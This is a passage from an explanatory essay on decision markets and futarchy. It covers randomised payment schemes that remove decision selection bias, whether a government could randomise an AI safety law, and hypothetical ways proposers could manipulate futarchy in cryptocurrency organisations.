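The chance of an option being chosen cancels out, so experts expect the same reward as if the decision maker were going to try every option, and they no longer gain by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

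In the energy example, suppose the company chooses the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. An honest expert still has a 5% chance of being paid for correcting the solar forecast, and that payment is 20 times as large, so it is worth 0.22 points on average. An expert who lies about wind now loses 0.32 points on average for the lie, because the company may choose wind and find out. Lying therefore earns −0.10 points in total, compared with 0.22 for honesty.

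The decision maker can make the chance of a bad choice as small as they like, but the payments grow as that chance shrinks. At a 0.1% chance, the payments are a thousand times as large. A sponsor who could lose at most $693 in an ordinary market with two outcomes would have to be ready to pay $693,000 if the unlikely option were chosen. The average cost wouldn't rise, but Chen and colleagues show that the worst loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Traders' losses would be multiplied too, so they would have to put up much more money.

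The guarantee covers one forecast at a time, so someone who plans to trade more than once may still gain by misleading others early and correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market.

Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no randomness, in which a company asks a single expert for a recommendation and pays them a share of the resulting profit. The expert then wants what the company wants. This loses a market's main advantage, which is combining what many people know. For AI policy, a government would also have to pay an adviser a share of the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe that, once avoided, nobody would see.

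### What randomising does to the bias

Dividing payments by the right probabilities can remove decision selection bias as well as the incentive to lie. In the earlier AI-law example, the law halved the risk, but selection bias made the price higher with the law (6.7%) than without it (3.7%).

Suppose legislators decided by lottery, with an 80% chance of passing the law if alarming signs appeared and a 20% chance if they didn't. Bets on the law would be multiplied by 1.25 (1/0.8) if it passed after the signs and by 5 (1/0.2) if it passed without them. The prices would then be 3.7% with the law and 7.4% without it, which are the true causal figures. But after seeing all the news, the legislature would have to state its exact chance of passing the law and then hold the lottery honestly.

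Adding a little randomness without changing the payments helps much less. If legislators flipped a coin in 5% of cases and decided the rest as before, the prices would be 6.5% and 3.9%, and the law would still look harmful.

A cleaner design counts bets only when the decision is random. The government announces that 99.9% of the time it will void every bet and use the prices however it likes. The other 0.1% of the time, it will flip a coin to decide whether to pass the law, and the bets will stand. Alarming signs can't affect the coin flip, so traders price the effect of the law itself.

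Such bets would almost always be void, so the rewards would again have to be about a thousand times as large. One suggestion is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and pick one at random, with only the bets in that market counting. Traders could then use the same money in all of them, since they could lose it in only one. But a government would need 1,000 policy questions and would have to decide one of them by flipping a coin.

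The essay on parasitism argues that this design would let companies buy policy decisions. Suppose the government decides by coin flip in 1% of cases and follows the prices in 80% of the rest. A company that wants a contract it doesn't deserve bids up its own price. This wins it the contract in about 79% of cases, but its bets count only in the 0.5% of cases where the coin picks it. The company could therefore stake up to about 158 times the value of the contract and still break even. An honest trader who bet against it would have to tie up a similar amount for the same 0.5% chance of a payout.

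Sharing money between many markets would help honest traders oppose the company, but it would also make the company's bets cheaper. When traders care only about their winnings, Chen and colleagues' scheme produces causal prices that a government can also act on, so the essay's conclusion that no payment scheme can do this is too strong. The example does show that a rare lottery gives little protection against someone who would gain far more from the policy than from the bet.

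### Could a government randomise an AI law?

Hanson points out in *Decision Selection Bias* that randomly blocking a good change usually does less harm than randomly making a bad one, so he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. This would produce good estimates of what happens without a change, although the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. In the bronze bull example, traders would learn from random rejections that a rejection needn't mean disaster, and the price without the statue would rise to about 90. For a fully unbiased estimate, bets would have to count only when the rejection was random, because the other rejections still happen for a reason.

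Occasionally rejecting a beneficial AI law could add little risk on average. If the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 3.7 percentage points, rejecting it 5% of the time would add about 0.19 points, and rejecting it 0.1% of the time would add less than 0.004.

Keeping the promise would be much harder. Officials would have to block a law because of a random number, even though they and the market both thought the law would halve the danger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not believe a decision maker who promises this, and traders who don't believe it have no reason to price the unlikely option carefully. Legislators could also pass the same bill a week later, and a rejection that lasts a week is almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe by 2036. For the bets to be meaningful, several later legislatures would have to leave the law unpassed for years, even if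 new dangers appeared.

An international moratorium would be harder still, because every country that signed would have to accept the result of the lottery.

Smaller decisions are more promising. For example, a regulator could choose at random which large AI developer to inspect first, or which of two testing rules to apply for a year. An ordinary trial needs many companies to average out the differences between them, but there are only a few leading AI developers. A decision market, however, needs only one truly random draw, because traders estimate the outcomes and the draw gives them a reason to be accurate. The outcome would have to be measurable within the year, such as the number of serious security failures, so choosing a good proxy would still be a problem.

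### Futarchy in cryptocurrency organisations

Cryptocurrency projects such as MetaDAO have used futarchy, usually measuring welfare by the price of their own token. This avoids two of the difficulties with AI policy, because members agree that they want the token to be worth more, and they can see its price immediately instead of waiting until 2036. Even the essay on parasitism accepts that futarchy may suit such projects, because confidence affects a token's value so much that a policy which signals confidence may raise the token's value.

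Manipulation may still be a serious problem. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes several ways to get a harmful proposal through such a system. In its hypothetical examples, a proposal passes if the token's price given approval is at least 2% above its price given rejection.

In one example, a proposer asks a project for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. The project's token would be worth 99 cents if the project paid and got nothing, but the proposer keeps the token's conditional price at $1.02 by buying from anyone who sells. If sceptics sell 4 million tokens and the proposer doesn't deliver, the proposer loses 3 cents on each, or $120,000. That is less than the cost of the work, so the proposer takes the $300,000 and delivers nothing. If sceptics sell 10 million, the loss from not delivering would be $300,000, so the proposer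 does the work and the tokens turn out to be worth the $1.02 the proposer paid for them.

In another example, a proposer deliberately exploits decision selection bias. A $600,000 advertising campaign is worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins it and $100,000 if not. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the project would lose $280,000 on average. But if the proposer submits the plan before anyone knows whether the exchange will join, traders price approval mainly on the futures in which it does. An AI bill that left its most important details to a future regulator could benefit in the same way if traders expected it to pass only when those details turned out well.

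A proposer can also be deliberately vague. Sceptics then hesitate to bet against the plan, because the proposer might be withholding favourable details to profit from them.

Sabotage is the threat that carries over most directly to AI. A company that provides trading services asks for a $500,000 grant worth only $100,000 to the project, and threatens to leave if it doesn't get the money. The threat lowers the token's price given rejection to 96.5 cents. The price given approval is 99 cents, which is more than 2% higher, so the grant passes. These prices are accurate, because paying is better for the project than losing the company. An AI developer could do the same to a safety law by threatening to move its laboratories abroad if the law passes. That would lower the price given passage, and a government that had promised to follow the prices would have to give in.

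The essay recommends enforceable contracts, markets in which people who don't own the token can bet against proposals, and random decisions like those described above. It argues that someone must also reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers would have a great deal of power, since they could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. For AI policy, the companies and campaigners who now lobby legislators would have a strong reason to lobby the reviewers.

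One reader thought the danger was mostly theoretical and gave an example from Kleros, a blockchain project that settles disputes. Someone had asked Kleros for a developer job at above the market rate, although it had no vacancies and was cutting costs. The salary might have taken 1% or 2% of the project's value, but the reader would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because approval would suggest that more people could get money the same way. If most traders think like this, small thefts become much harder to get approved. The essay's author replied that passing one bad proposal doesn't weaken the 2% test for the next. On that view, approval only reveals that the project was already easy to exploit, and the reader's lower price is an example of decision selection bias.
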